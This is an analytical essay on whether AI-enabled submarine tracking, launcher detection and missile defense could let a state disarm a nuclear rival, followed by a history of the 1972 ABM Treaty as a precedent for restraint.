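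Stefanick accepts that wakes can sometimes appear on radar, but he knows of no evidence that radar can reliably find a submarine moving slowly at great depth. The Maritime Executive's *CSSC Researchers Claim to Track Fast-Moving Submarines From Above* (2024) describes a claim by Chinese shipbuilding researchers that they could track submarines moving faster than 20 knots by their surface ripples. An attack submarine in a hurry might go that fast, but a missile submarine on patrol can move at only a few knots. The lasers would need clear weather, and a submarine could try to stay below their reach.

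In August 2025, a team led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute described an AI system that combines data from sonar buoys, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of water temperature and salinity. Chen reports in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that the system could reduce a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent. But DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) explains that the figure comes from computer simulations. Paul Schmitt, who is affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that a fully networked system of this kind is an interesting goal but seems optimistic.

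Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal examined the same claim in *Chinese Submarine Warfare* (2025), published by the British defense think tank RUSI. They point out that the simulation assumes many interlinked layers of sensors and, presumably, good data on what the target sounds like. China could perhaps install such sensors in waters it controls or at chokepoints, but would find that far harder in the open Pacific, where American missile submarines can hide.

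The Chinese system might therefore do more to protect China's deterrent than to threaten America's. If it worked as described, American attack submarines would have trouble entering the waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol. Black and Kaushal add that China's longer-range JL-3 missile could reach much of the western United States from waters near the Bohai Sea, so the submarines carrying it would not have to leave those waters. Horowitz (2026) told the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission that China is also building underwater drones, including some larger than any other country has planned. Drones of that size could carry more sensors and batteries, which addresses one of Stefanick's objections, though China too would find them easier to use close to home.

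The evidence suggests that missile submarines would probably survive an attack for the next decade or two, but it is much stronger for American submarines than for Chinese ones. China has only about six modern missile submarines, which are noisier than American ones and operate in a limited area. They rely more on the defenses around that area than on stealth, so an attacker that could suppress those defenses would have a better chance of finding them than if it had to search a whole ocean.

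### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are a better target for AI because they sit on land, where radar works. Winter-Levy also points out that China parades its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can gather pictures to train software on.

Lieber and Press also studied this problem in their 2017 article by mapping how much of North Korea's road network American and allied radar could watch. They estimated that drones outside North Korean airspace could cover roughly half the roads, and that adding stealthy drones over the country would bring coverage close to complete. But China is about 80 times the size of North Korea and has much better air defenses.

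Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, modeled an American first strike on China in *Living with Uncertainty* (2020). He concluded that China could not be assured of retaliating, and that the country's deterrent worked because Washington could not be sure of destroying China's whole nuclear arsenal. China has roughly doubled that arsenal since then. AI could still undermine this kind of deterrent by making American planners more confident in what they knew, even if it did not help them destroy more missiles.

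Planners would struggle to gain that confidence because a mobile launcher can travel far between the last sighting and the explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that a launcher drives at 40 kilometers an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometers. After a half-hour delay, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometers, and covering that circle would take at least 44 warheads. With a ten-minute delay, the minimum falls to five. The roughly 1,800 warheads that the United States can deliver promptly would cover only 40 launchers at 44 warheads each, but 360 at five each. A launcher confined to a few roads would be easier to hit.

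Faster image analysis would therefore let an attacker use far fewer warheads, but it cannot shorten the delay below the missile's flight time unless the warhead can change course on the way. The number of warheads required also grows with the square of the launcher's speed. A launcher driving at 80 kilometers an hour would force the attacker to use about 20 warheads even with the ten-minute delay, so driving faster is a powerful countermeasure.

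The launchers' owner has other cheap countermeasures. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald, a former Carnegie researcher, on hiding roads under netting and building vehicles that look and move like launchers. Four decoys for each real launcher would make an attacker strike five vehicles instead of one. In a crisis the owner could also damage the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, but attacking the satellites might start a war.

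In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Geist thinks AI will help the side that is hiding. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), the book describes "fog-of-war machines", deception systems that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and misleading radar returns. Geist argues that limits on reasoning under uncertainty make total awareness impossible, however much data a state collects. Lin (2025) used the heading "More Data Is Not the Answer" in a review for the Arms Control Association. The argument is weaker for a surprise attack, since a state that expects no attack may not have its deception systems running.

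That weakness matters because, as Pimpale observes, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers parked at known bases in peacetime. An attacker who struck without warning could hit the launchers there without tracking them, and would need to find only the few submarines at sea. Russia and China could keep more launchers on the move, but that is expensive and makes accidents more likely. This is the most dangerous gap in the argument that their deterrents would survive, because it depends on a decision about alert levels that has little to do with AI.

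### Intercepting what survives

Missile defense would have to stop whatever an attack missed. The 44 existing American interceptors try to hit warheads while they coast through space, where a lightweight decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it. Pimpale puts the chance that one interceptor hits its target at 55 percent. If misses were independent, stopping 99 percent of warheads would take six shots at each, or 216 interceptors for 36 warheads. But the misses would probably not be independent, because a decoy that fools one interceptor is likely to fool the next.

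AI would need reliable data on an adversary's real decoys to tell them from warheads. Winter-Levy expects adversaries to hide that data or corrupt it with misleading missile tests. They would also see a defense being developed over several years and could prepare for it.

Interceptors in orbit avoid the decoy problem by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment. In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18, a solid-fuel missile with a short burn, would take about 1,600 interceptors, and stopping ten launched together would take about 16,000. CBO's design for Golden Dome would use about half as many for the same task. The number needed depends heavily on how quickly the missile burns out and how fast the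 interceptor flies.

Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The panel estimates that these could engage about 60 missiles like the Hwasong-18 at once, far fewer than Russia could launch in a full attack. They might be enough to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, which is the role Pimpale gives them. Stopping the missiles from three submarines carrying 12 each would require about 58,000 interceptors, and more if each missile needed several shots. Even if the shield worked, a rival could use weapons that avoid it, such as Russia's nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port. Winter-Levy points to the Ukrainians who hid drones deep inside Russia before attacking its airfields.

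### How tracking and interception work together

A hypothetical example helps show why a state would want both abilities. Suppose a rival has only three submarines left, all at sea, each carrying 12 single-warhead missiles. The attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each submarine. The chance of sinking all three is 0.9³, or 73 percent, which leaves a 27 percent chance that at least one escapes.

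If the attacker cannot track submarines but intercepts each warhead with 99 percent probability, the chance of stopping all 36 is 0.99³⁶, or 70 percent, so the chance that at least one gets through is 30 percent. If the attacker has both abilities, a warhead lands only if a submarine escapes and the defense then misses, which has about a 3 percent chance of happening.

| The attacker's abilities | Chance that at least one warhead lands | Average number of warheads that land |
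|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 36 |
| Tracking only | 27% | 3.6 |
| Interception only | 30% | 0.36 |
| Both | 3% | 0.04 |

Giving up either ability raises the chance of retaliation about ninefold. That restores most of the deterrent if a president would find more than a one-in-four chance of losing a city unacceptable. The leading country could therefore reassure its rival a good deal without giving up both abilities, which also makes the promise easier to keep.

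The two concessions would differ in value to the rival, however. If the leader kept tracking and gave up interception, a submarine that escaped would land all 12 of its warheads. If it kept interception and gave up tracking, usually no more than one or two warheads would get through. On these numbers, the average retaliation is ten times larger when the leader gives up interception than when it gives up tracking.

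The example assumes that the events are independent and that the rival has no decoys. Decoys would weaken the defense most. If they reduced interception from 99 to 80 percent, at least one of the 36 warheads would almost certainly get through a defense working alone. A state with both abilities would face a 25 percent chance of being hit, barely below the 27 percent with tracking alone. Giving up the defense would then reassure the rival very little, and only giving up tracking would restore much of its deterrent. Putting three warheads on each missile would also help the rival, raising the chance that at least one lands from 30 to 66 percent against interception alone and from 3 to 9 percent against both abilities.

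The risks change if failures are not independent. If one flaw in the tracking software would hide all three submarines together, and that flaw had a 10 percent chance of occurring, the risk that any submarine escaped would fall from 27 to 10 percent, but any escape would involve all 36 missiles. Tracking and interception could also fail together. If both relied on the same satellites, and the rival had a 5 percent chance of blinding them, the combined risk would rise from about 3 percent to about 8. An attacker cannot learn from tests how likely such shared failures are, because it cannot rehearse against the rival's real submarines.

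The example also leaves out silos and mobile launchers. Each surviving land-based missile would add to the number the defense has to stop, so a rival can make up for weakness in one part of its forces by strengthening another.

### Whether AI would make it affordable

Pimpale expects the tenfold cut in hardware costs to come from savings on engineering, testing, paperwork and management, without any progress in robotics. To show how much aerospace companies spend on such work, he uses the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending and administration 21 to 22 percent. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to materials, technicians, launch operations and other production costs.

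These figures support a large saving but not a tenfold one. If AI eliminated all spending on research and administration, costs would fall by a factor of about two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that purchased parts contain a lot of hidden engineering. A star tracker, the camera a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components cost a few thousand. He also expects larger savings in defense, where security rules and documentation raise costs.

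His figures are also hard to apply to a shield, because Nitze's test depends on the price of each additional interceptor. A state that builds 100,000 interceptors spreads its research costs across all of them, so the price of the next one is mostly manufacturing, fuel and launch. AI without robots would save least on those. His argument works better for surveillance satellites and submarine-hunting drones, which a state would buy in smaller numbers and which depend more on design.

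Pimpale based his timetable on what AI could do in early 2026, when by his account it could complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person about an hour. He expected it to handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s. In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and large teams of agents work together on single projects. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so the doubts he reported about its creativity are out of date.

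The software he thought would arrive in the early 2030s may therefore be ready years sooner. This matters most for abilities that need no new hardware, such as combining existing satellite images to find mobile launchers, or searching a rival's command networks for flaws. It matters less for satellite constellations or drone fleets. Pimpale acknowledges that once AI has made design nearly instant, a program can go no faster than its physical experiments. If a ten-year program includes four years of building and testing at sea, even unlimited intelligence cannot shorten the program to less than four years without speeding up that work.

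Faster AI also changes what the defender can do. Pimpale assumed that Russia would have to use freely available models several years behind the best ones. By late 2026 the best such models, which are Chinese, were only months behind. Russia could use them to design decoys, check its command networks and plan the movements of its launchers, if it trusted foreign software, and China could do the same with its own models.

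Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to break out once it had a sufficient AI lead. He put the American lead over China at about seven months. In a two-year breakout, a rival seven months behind would spend most of that time with AI at least as good as the leader had at the start. For his forecast to hold, the lead would therefore have to widen, perhaps because AI speeds up its own development or because governments stop secrets from leaking. The breakout could begin earlier than he expected, but faster agents alone would not create the gap it requires.

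*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, falls between Pimpale's and Winter-Levy's positions. It argues that counterforce alone is unlikely to work, but that a first strike is plausible if missile defense can stop the surviving weapons. It concludes that the United States could "probably not" undermine China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. It considers Russia more exposed because it lacks such an industry, and smaller nuclear powers the most vulnerable. This ranking is persuasive, though Russia's thousands of warheads should give it considerable time.

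### How sure an attacker would have to be

Leaders might be unwilling to order a disarming strike even if it were technically possible. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe that the system had seen through every decoy, then risk the country's cities on that belief. The strike would have to destroy all the submarines, launchers and silos within minutes of one another, on the first attempt.

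An attacker could not test the plan properly, either. Software for disabling a rival's command system might work against a model of the network but fail against the real one, and testing it there might look like the start of an attack. Cutting communications also may not prevent retaliation. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order a launch, and the commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

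Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders did not want to be the aggressors in a new war. He also thinks armed forces adopt technology much more slowly than laboratories develop it. Even after an overnight breakthrough, officers would need time to test the technology, rewrite their plans and rehearse.

These are strong reasons to doubt that a cautious president would launch a disarming strike, but weaker reasons for a rival to relax. Pimpale points out that a state could build its superiority openly and use it as a threat. The lagging state might give in without a war if it expected to lose one. The leading state would then not need to be certain its plan would work, as long as the rival was worried enough that it might.

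Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very rapid AI progress. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI turns into military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, its nuclear forces may be vulnerable for a time. A state that missed a hidden software breakthrough would have no reason to start adapting, so the argument that nuclear forces would survive applies to rivals that see the danger coming.

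### What would settle the dispute

Military trials could help settle some of the disagreement. The decisive trial at sea would test whether a network of sensors can follow a quiet submarine, moving slowly and deep, for several weeks without losing it or producing many false contacts. The United States and China could each run this trial against their own submarines. On land, an air force could hide launchers and decoys from its own satellites and count how many the software found. A missile defense trial would use a salvo with realistic decoys whose design the defenders did not know in advance.

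Outsiders can track hardware prices more easily. If AI is cutting costs as Pimpale expects, satellites and interceptors should become much cheaper over the next few years, first in commercial spaceflight and then in defense. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028. That will give some indication of what such satellites can detect and how quickly the country can build more.

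Governments would keep the most important results secret, though. A navy that learned to track its rival's submarines would not announce it, and a navy that discovered its own submarines were easy to find would be even less likely to. Outsiders can look instead at what governments buy. The United States still treats its new class of missile submarines as the Navy's top priority, which suggests that the people with the best information expect submarines to stay hard to find. This evidence is imperfect because such programs take decades and are hard to stop.

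A May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which Su and colleagues describe, warns that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could threaten American missile submarines, and argues for putting missiles on trucks as a hedge. American submarines are the hardest to find, so governments with noisier ones have more reason to worry.

Governments can do great harm by acting on the worry that AI could disarm a nuclear power, even if it is wrong. Geist argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could have a huge effect on nuclear stability without making any retaliatory force vulnerable. Chinese researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about American technology for tracking mobile launchers, which they expected to threaten their ability to retaliate once it matured. Two years later, a retired officer of China's missile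 force said that China could retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

Winter-Levy says a frightened government may adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation, drive its launchers faster, which causes more accidents, or talk to its forces less often for fear of eavesdropping. Su and colleagues report that Pakistan has developed missiles with several warheads partly in response to India's missile defenses. All of these steps make a second strike more secure, but most also make an accidental war more likely.

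A leader that agrees with Stefanick would therefore lose little by promising to forgo submarine tracking, and the promise could still reassure a rival that agrees with Pimpale. The hardest case is if both governments come to agree with Pimpale, because the rival would then want the promise most and the leader would lose most by making it.

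## The 1972 ABM Treaty: what was given up and why

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, 1972, agreeing that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would defend its whole territory against the other's missiles. The treaty lasted almost thirty years and is the closest precedent for how a state leading in AI might promise not to neutralize its rivals' nuclear deterrents. But neither superpower had a missile defense that worked well, so both mostly gave up the prospect of one, whereas a state that had learned to stop its rival's missiles would be giving up a defense it could use.

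### The terms

Under Article I of the treaty, neither side could deploy a defense of its national territory or "provide a base for such a defense" (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, 1972). Article III made an exception for two sites in each country, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors at each. Launchers had to be within 150 kilometers of their site's center, and the two centers had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains that this distance kept the two sites from merging into a regional defense.

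Neither country wanted both of the sites the treaty allowed, one to defend its capital and one to defend its missile silos. The Soviet Union was already defending Moscow, and the United States was building a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, to protect Minuteman silos. According to *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), the Soviets had no interest in a site for their silos, and Congress would not pay for one in Washington. The 1974 protocol limited each country to a single site, which it could move once.

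A hundred interceptors could have stopped only a small part of a full Soviet attack. A separate five-year agreement, signed on the same day, let the Soviet Union keep 1,618 launchers for land-based long-range missiles. Even if every American interceptor had destroyed a missile, about 94 percent of that force would have gotten through, and the Soviets also had missiles on submarines.

Some of the treaty's most detailed provisions kept a hundred launchers from firing more than a hundred shots. Article V banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. The two delegations also initialed seven agreed statements, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), one of which extended the ban to interceptors with several independently guided warheads.

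Article V also prohibited defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. For these, the two governments gave up development and testing as well as deployment. A country can spread mobile launchers across its territory much faster than it can build fixed sites, and satellites pass over most of the planet. The first test of an interceptor in orbit, such as those planned for Golden Dome, would have violated the article. Article IX forbade either side to get around the limits by putting its defenses on an ally's soil.

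Ordinary antiaircraft missiles were harder to deal with because the Soviet Union had thousands of them, and American officials worried that engineers could upgrade some to hit warheads. Article VI banned such upgrades and any testing of these missiles "in an ABM mode". The American delegation listed what it would count as such a test, including a flight against a target that moved like a long-range missile, or to an altitude unsuited to air defense. Satellites cannot show what a missile is capable of, but a state's sensors can follow a test flight, and few generals would rely on an untested upgrade to defend their country.

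### Why large radars mattered most

A missile defense needs radar to find incoming warheads, track them and guide interceptors toward them. A government might stockpile interceptors in secret, because they can be mass-produced and stored in a warehouse. But in 1972, a radar powerful enough for missile defense was a large building. The larger of the two radars at Grand Forks was about as tall as a ten-story building, and the site took from 1970 to 1975 to complete. Satellites could photograph such a project long before it was operational.

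The ban on a "base" for a national defense was aimed largely at these radars. The State Department (1972) told Nixon that the ban applied even to radars deployed for other purposes, if a nationwide system could use them.

Negotiators used a radar's "potential", its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters, to separate dangerous radars from ordinary ones. With a few exceptions, they set the limit at three million, which a radar with a 100-square-meter antenna would reach at an average power of 30 kilowatts.

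That product largely determines how far a radar can see while searching the sky. The echo from a warhead weakens with the fourth power of its distance. For a given area of sky searched in a given time,

range ∝ (power × antenna area)^(1/4).

A radar with twice the permitted potential would therefore detect warheads only about 19 percent farther away, so cheating by a small amount gained little. Doubling the range took sixteen times the potential. The extra range mattered because warheads travel about seven kilometers a second. Detecting one 2,000 kilometers away gives the defender almost five minutes, compared with less than two and a half at 1,000 kilometers.

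Early-warning radars are also large and powerful, but the negotiators did not want to ban them, because a government that expects to see an attack coming has less reason to fear a surprise attack. Article VI required each side to place any new ones along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles but is badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior.

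The Soviet Union broke this rule. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometers from any border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose for which the agreed statements allowed radars of any size. The building's design and direction made that hard to believe, but Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989, when Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze acknowledged it. The Soviets tore down the unfinished radar. The United States had discovered the violation years before it could have mattered militarily.

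### Defenses that nobody had built

The negotiators also tried to cover technology that did not exist yet. Lasers, for example, might one day destroy warheads without interceptor missiles, which would make a treaty that limited only missiles, launchers and radars useless.

Article II defined a missile defense by its purpose, stopping long-range missiles or their warheads in flight, and added that such systems "currently" consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. Article III banned all deployments except those it listed, and it listed only those three components. Under the State Department's 1972 interpretation, neither side could deploy a laser in place of an interceptor.

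As a further safeguard, Agreed Statement D required the two countries to discuss specific limits on any future defenses based on "other physical principles" and to agree on any amendment. The ban on deploying such defenses would stay in place until they agreed, so a country that invented one would have to persuade the other to change the rules.

Burr notes that the limits on futuristic systems took difficult negotiations, and that the treaty left room to develop land-based lasers. Each side could test a fixed laser at an agreed test range but could not deploy it, and Article V banned even testing one in orbit.

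Statement D became the subject of a dispute in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted to test missile defenses in space. Its lawyers argued that the treaty's definition of an ABM system covered only the kinds of components that existed in 1972. They reasoned that Statement D would have been unnecessary if Article III already banned new kinds of defense. On their reading, the statement was the only rule for such systems, and it restricted deployment but not testing. Several of the treaty's negotiators rejected this interpretation, and the Clinton administration returned to the older one.

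The drafters of an AI agreement would face a similar choice. They could define a forbidden ability by function, such as tracking a rival's missile submarines, which would cover methods nobody has thought of yet. But navies also hunt attack submarines with many of the same sensors, so such a ban would be either very broad or easy to evade. The ABM Treaty's definition worked better because missile defenses are almost the only systems that need to destroy long-range missiles in flight.

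### Checking compliance and leaving

Under Article XII, each country verified the other's compliance through national technical means, its own satellites and sensors, without sending inspectors. Each agreed not to interfere with the other's systems, and the State Department gave interference with an orbiting satellite as an example of a violation. Each also promised not to deliberately conceal anything to impede verification, though it did not have to change its existing construction practices.

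These methods could reveal a radar, a launch site or a flight test, but not a laboratory's work, and the negotiators set the treaty's limits accordingly. The treaty banned testing and deploying exotic defenses but not research that stopped short of testing (Maurer, 2018, *The Purposes of Arms Control*).

A total ban on missile defense would have been easier to verify, because any test would have been proof of cheating. Some American officials wanted one for that reason. Their opponents in the Pentagon preferred to accept a higher risk of Soviet cheating and keep the right to test. A state leading in AI would probably be similarly tempted to accept weaker verification so that it could resume development later.

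Article XIII created the Standing Consultative Commission, where representatives of the two governments could raise concerns and offer information in private. The United States complained there about a radar from the Soviet SA-5 antiaircraft system, which it suspected the Soviets had used to track long-range missiles during tests. According to a 1978 State Department report, the activity stopped soon after the United States raised the issue.

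Article XV let either country withdraw after six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests. The Soviet delegates and some American officials thought the clause unnecessary, but members of Nixon's national security staff and the Pentagon insisted on it. The American delegation also stated that failure to agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years could justify withdrawal. No such agreement was in force when the five years ended in 1977, but the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty.

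The treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice, but in practice a rival would have had much longer warning, because the site at Grand Forks had taken about five years to build and a nationwide defense would have needed several like it. If a state already had the essential parts of a defense, or needed only to install new software, six months might be all the warning its rival got.

### How Moscow came to accept the idea

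Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, thought missile defenses would set off a race that neither side could win. He estimated within the government that if the United States spent $10 billion on a defense, Moscow did nothing in response, and the United States then struck first, the Soviet Union would lose about 70 million people and the United States about 15 million. But he expected Moscow to add missiles until it could again kill about 80 million Americans after absorbing a first strike. Washington would then have to expand its defenses and its own missile force. He foresaw this continuing for two decades. "What an insane road we are both following," he said in June 1967 (National Security Archive 2021).

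Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, at first took almost the opposite view. In London that February he told reporters that a missile defense might cost more than offensive missiles but was meant to save lives. In June, President Johnson brought McNamara to a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, to make the case against such defenses. McNamara later recalled that Kosygin went red in the face, pounded the table and said that defense was moral and offense immoral.

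The official records describe calmer discussions. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Kosygin objects that the American proposals seemed to cover only defensive systems, and Johnson answers that he wants to discuss offensive ones too. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* summarizes another exchange, in which Kosygin was "still shocked" that McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and thought this was a commercial way to look at the problem.

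McNamara had also made his case badly. According to an August 1967 record in the National Security Archive, a Soviet diplomat said it had been a mistake to have him speak before so many people. The American who drafted the record noted that the lunch ended before McNamara had finished. The conversation also suggested that Soviet officials had argued over missile defense at length, and that their diplomats could not rebut the military's technical objections.

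Kosygin's complaint was reasonable. The United States was still ahead in long-range missiles in 1967, so a limit on defenses alone would have left the Soviet Union facing a larger American force without protection. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had nearly caught up. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that Soviet leaders would not sign an agreement that locked in an American lead, and that equality in numbers made agreement possible.

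In September 1967, McNamara announced that the United States would build a light missile defense against China after all, because Johnson feared that conservatives would punish him for leaving the country undefended. In June 1968, days after the Senate voted to go ahead with the system, Moscow said it was ready for talks. Soviet engineers were also having trouble with Moscow's missile defense. The CIA reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had cut back their plans considerably, probably because they recognized that an attacker could overwhelm the system or exhaust its interceptors.

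By the time formal talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, was worried that missile defenses were destabilizing. McNamara's reasoning may have persuaded Moscow. Alternatively, Soviet leaders may have come to fear an American defense more than they valued their own, and found a respectable argument for stopping it. The Soviet record is too thin to settle this, but the timing fits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

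According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2021), General Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet participant, later gave a more practical motive, saying that the treaty freed the Soviet Union to concentrate its resources on new land-based missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The institute, which favors missile defense, offers this as evidence that American restraint does not lead to Soviet restraint.

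Detinov's remark weakens one argument for the treaty. In June 1972 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limiting defenses would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons. Both sides then deployed thousands more warheads. *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* (Perkovich 2021), a review of a book on the period, answers that the treaty helped prevent an even more wasteful race. That is probably right, since a large missile defense would have given each side another reason to build warheads, but we can't observe what would have happened without the treaty. The treaty did achieve something narrower, in that each side could count on its missiles getting through, even as the number of missiles aimed at it kept growing.

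### Whether anyone chose to be vulnerable

Supporters and critics have often agreed that the treaty deliberately left both populations exposed. Thomas Schelling praised it because neither country could build an effective defense and each would remain open to devastating retaliation. Spring (1998), in *The ABM*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, condemned the treaty for the same reason, writing that McNamara had planned to keep both countries "essentially defenseless" and that Nixon had turned the plan into a treaty.

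Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, believed that missile defenses would upset a stable balance and wanted to stop them. The Soviets proposed that the treaty explicitly ban nationwide missile defenses, and the Americans readily accepted.

But Nixon and Kissinger did not start from that belief. In a May 1969 memo, Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on missile defenses was "probably not in our interest" because it would make it easier for the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He doubted that a president's resolve in a crisis would be "unaffected by the magnitude of Soviet nuclear retaliatory capability." Matthew Kroenig made a similar argument decades later, that the side with less to lose can hold out longer.

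The Nixon administration planned twelve sites for its missile defense program, Safeguard. Nixon wanted the program partly because he hoped to trade limits on it for a halt to the Soviet missile buildup. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) describes how the backlash against the Vietnam War turned into a revolt against new weapons generally. In August 1969, the Senate split 50–50 on Safeguard's first phase, which survived only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

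Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better defense than the Soviets could build, and they had wanted all twelve sites. Once they saw that Congress would not pay for them, they began to favor a strict limit, because it would hold the Soviets to whatever level of defense Congress would fund for the United States. In Maurer's account, Laird and Packard ended up supporting much the same proposal as Smith and Rogers, for nearly opposite reasons.

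In April 1970 the Americans proposed very low limits, including an option to defend only the two capitals. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have strengthened their case to Congress for more sites. The Soviets accepted in principle almost at once. Laird worried that the news would leak and make it even harder to win money for Safeguard.

The Pentagon's next moves are the best evidence that it had not chosen vulnerability on principle, since it raised its demands each time money seemed available. Laird and Packard regretted the offer when that summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might fund more sites to protect missile silos. In 1971, the American side asked for four sites to the Soviets' one, and later for two to one. The Pentagon then proposed putting thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while the Soviets kept only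 their site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that Moscow would accept only equality.

The White House tapes support this interpretation. In the Office of the Historian's *Conversation Between President Nixon and his Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, recorded a week before the signing, Kissinger complained that they had given away too much on missile defense. Nixon replied, "How were we going to get it through the Senate?" and added that "we couldn't get any more ABM sites if it were flying." Both men were planning how to win over hawkish senators, and Kissinger tended to tell Nixon what he wanted to hear, so their private words are an imperfect guide to what they believed. Still, if they had wanted the treaty all along, they had no reason to pretend to each other that Congress had forced them into it.

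In public, Nixon used the theorists' argument, telling Congress that the agreements "enhanced the security of both nations" by limiting a wasteful and dangerous arms race. He was running for reelection and, as Cameron notes, knew that he could not avoid what he called the peace issue. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

The Nixon administration kept developing weapons wherever the agreements allowed. It estimated that the United States would have about 3,200 MIRV warheads by 1977. It was also working on the Trident submarine missile, the B-1 bomber and a new land-based missile. Defense Secretary Laird told senators in June 1972 that the country would "vigorously pursue a comprehensive ABM technology program" even under the treaty.

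The political scientist Brendan Green sees these choices as a consistent strategy. In his 2020 book *The Revolution that Failed*, he argues that American leaders never accepted that nuclear competition had become pointless. In his view, they used arms control to shift the competition from numbers of weapons, which Congress was reluctant to pay for, to technology, where they expected to win. The reviews in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) are largely admiring. But Charles Glaser, a theorist whom Green criticizes, doubts that the nuclear balance was ever as fragile as Green claims, and thinks he underestimates the military's influence.

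These historians are more convincing than Schelling or Spring about the motives of Nixon, Kissinger and Laird, but McNamara's argument had more influence than their account may suggest. Senators opposed Safeguard partly for its cost and technical flaws and partly for fear of an arms race. The reasoning about mutual vulnerability therefore affected the decision through Congress's control of funding, even though it had not persuaded Nixon. The treaty was a deliberate choice for Smith, Rogers and many senators, but a second-best outcome for Nixon, Kissinger and Laird.

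That is encouraging for restraint in AI, because a leader can agree to mutual vulnerability without believing in it. It is also discouraging, because Laird and Packard saw the treaty as a way to hold the Soviets back while American technology improved, and they had kept the test ranges, the research and the exit clause for when Congress changed its mind.

### What made the bargain possible

The two superpowers had roughly equal nuclear forces. Under the agreements, the Soviet Union kept more missile launchers and the United States expected to have more warheads, but neither could hope to disarm the other. Moscow wanted to stop Safeguard and Washington wanted to slow the Soviet missile buildup, and the framework that broke the deadlock in May 1971 linked the two. A state with a decisive lead in AI would not be its rival's equal, and the rival would have less to offer in a trade. But the best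 Chinese models are only months behind, so Washington and Beijing are closer to the 1972 position than they would be if one of them pulled away.

The technology was also weak. Safeguard's interceptors carried nuclear warheads, whose explosions could blind the defender's own radars. Nixon's science advisers and Bell Laboratories, which worked on the system, had doubts about it, according to the National Security Archive's account of early missile defense. The Grand Forks site became fully operational in September 1975, and Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. A weapon like that is much easier to give up than one that works. An AI leader would have this advantage only if it made its promise before a breakthrough. Governments still have it for submarine tracking and defense against a full-scale attack, since nobody has shown that either would work.

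The ABM Treaty's symmetrical terms are the feature an AI leader could most easily copy. The United States tried and failed to get four sites for itself and one for the Soviet Union, while equal numbers let each government tell its public that the deal was fair. But equal terms can have unequal effects. Under a ban on submarine-tracking networks, the country closest to building one would give up the most. In 1972 the Pentagon believed the United States was in that position with missile defense, and it accepted equal limits mainly because Congress had ruled out the alternative. An AI leader with a willing legislature and plenty of money might see no reason to accept them.

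Finally, both governments could see what they had agreed to limit. Today a rival could still count interceptors in orbit and might notice ships laying sensors on the seabed, but it could not see a program that finds submarines in recordings a navy already has. The 1972 negotiators could also multiply a radar's power by the area of its antenna and set a threshold above which it was dangerous, but nobody has a comparable threshold for software.

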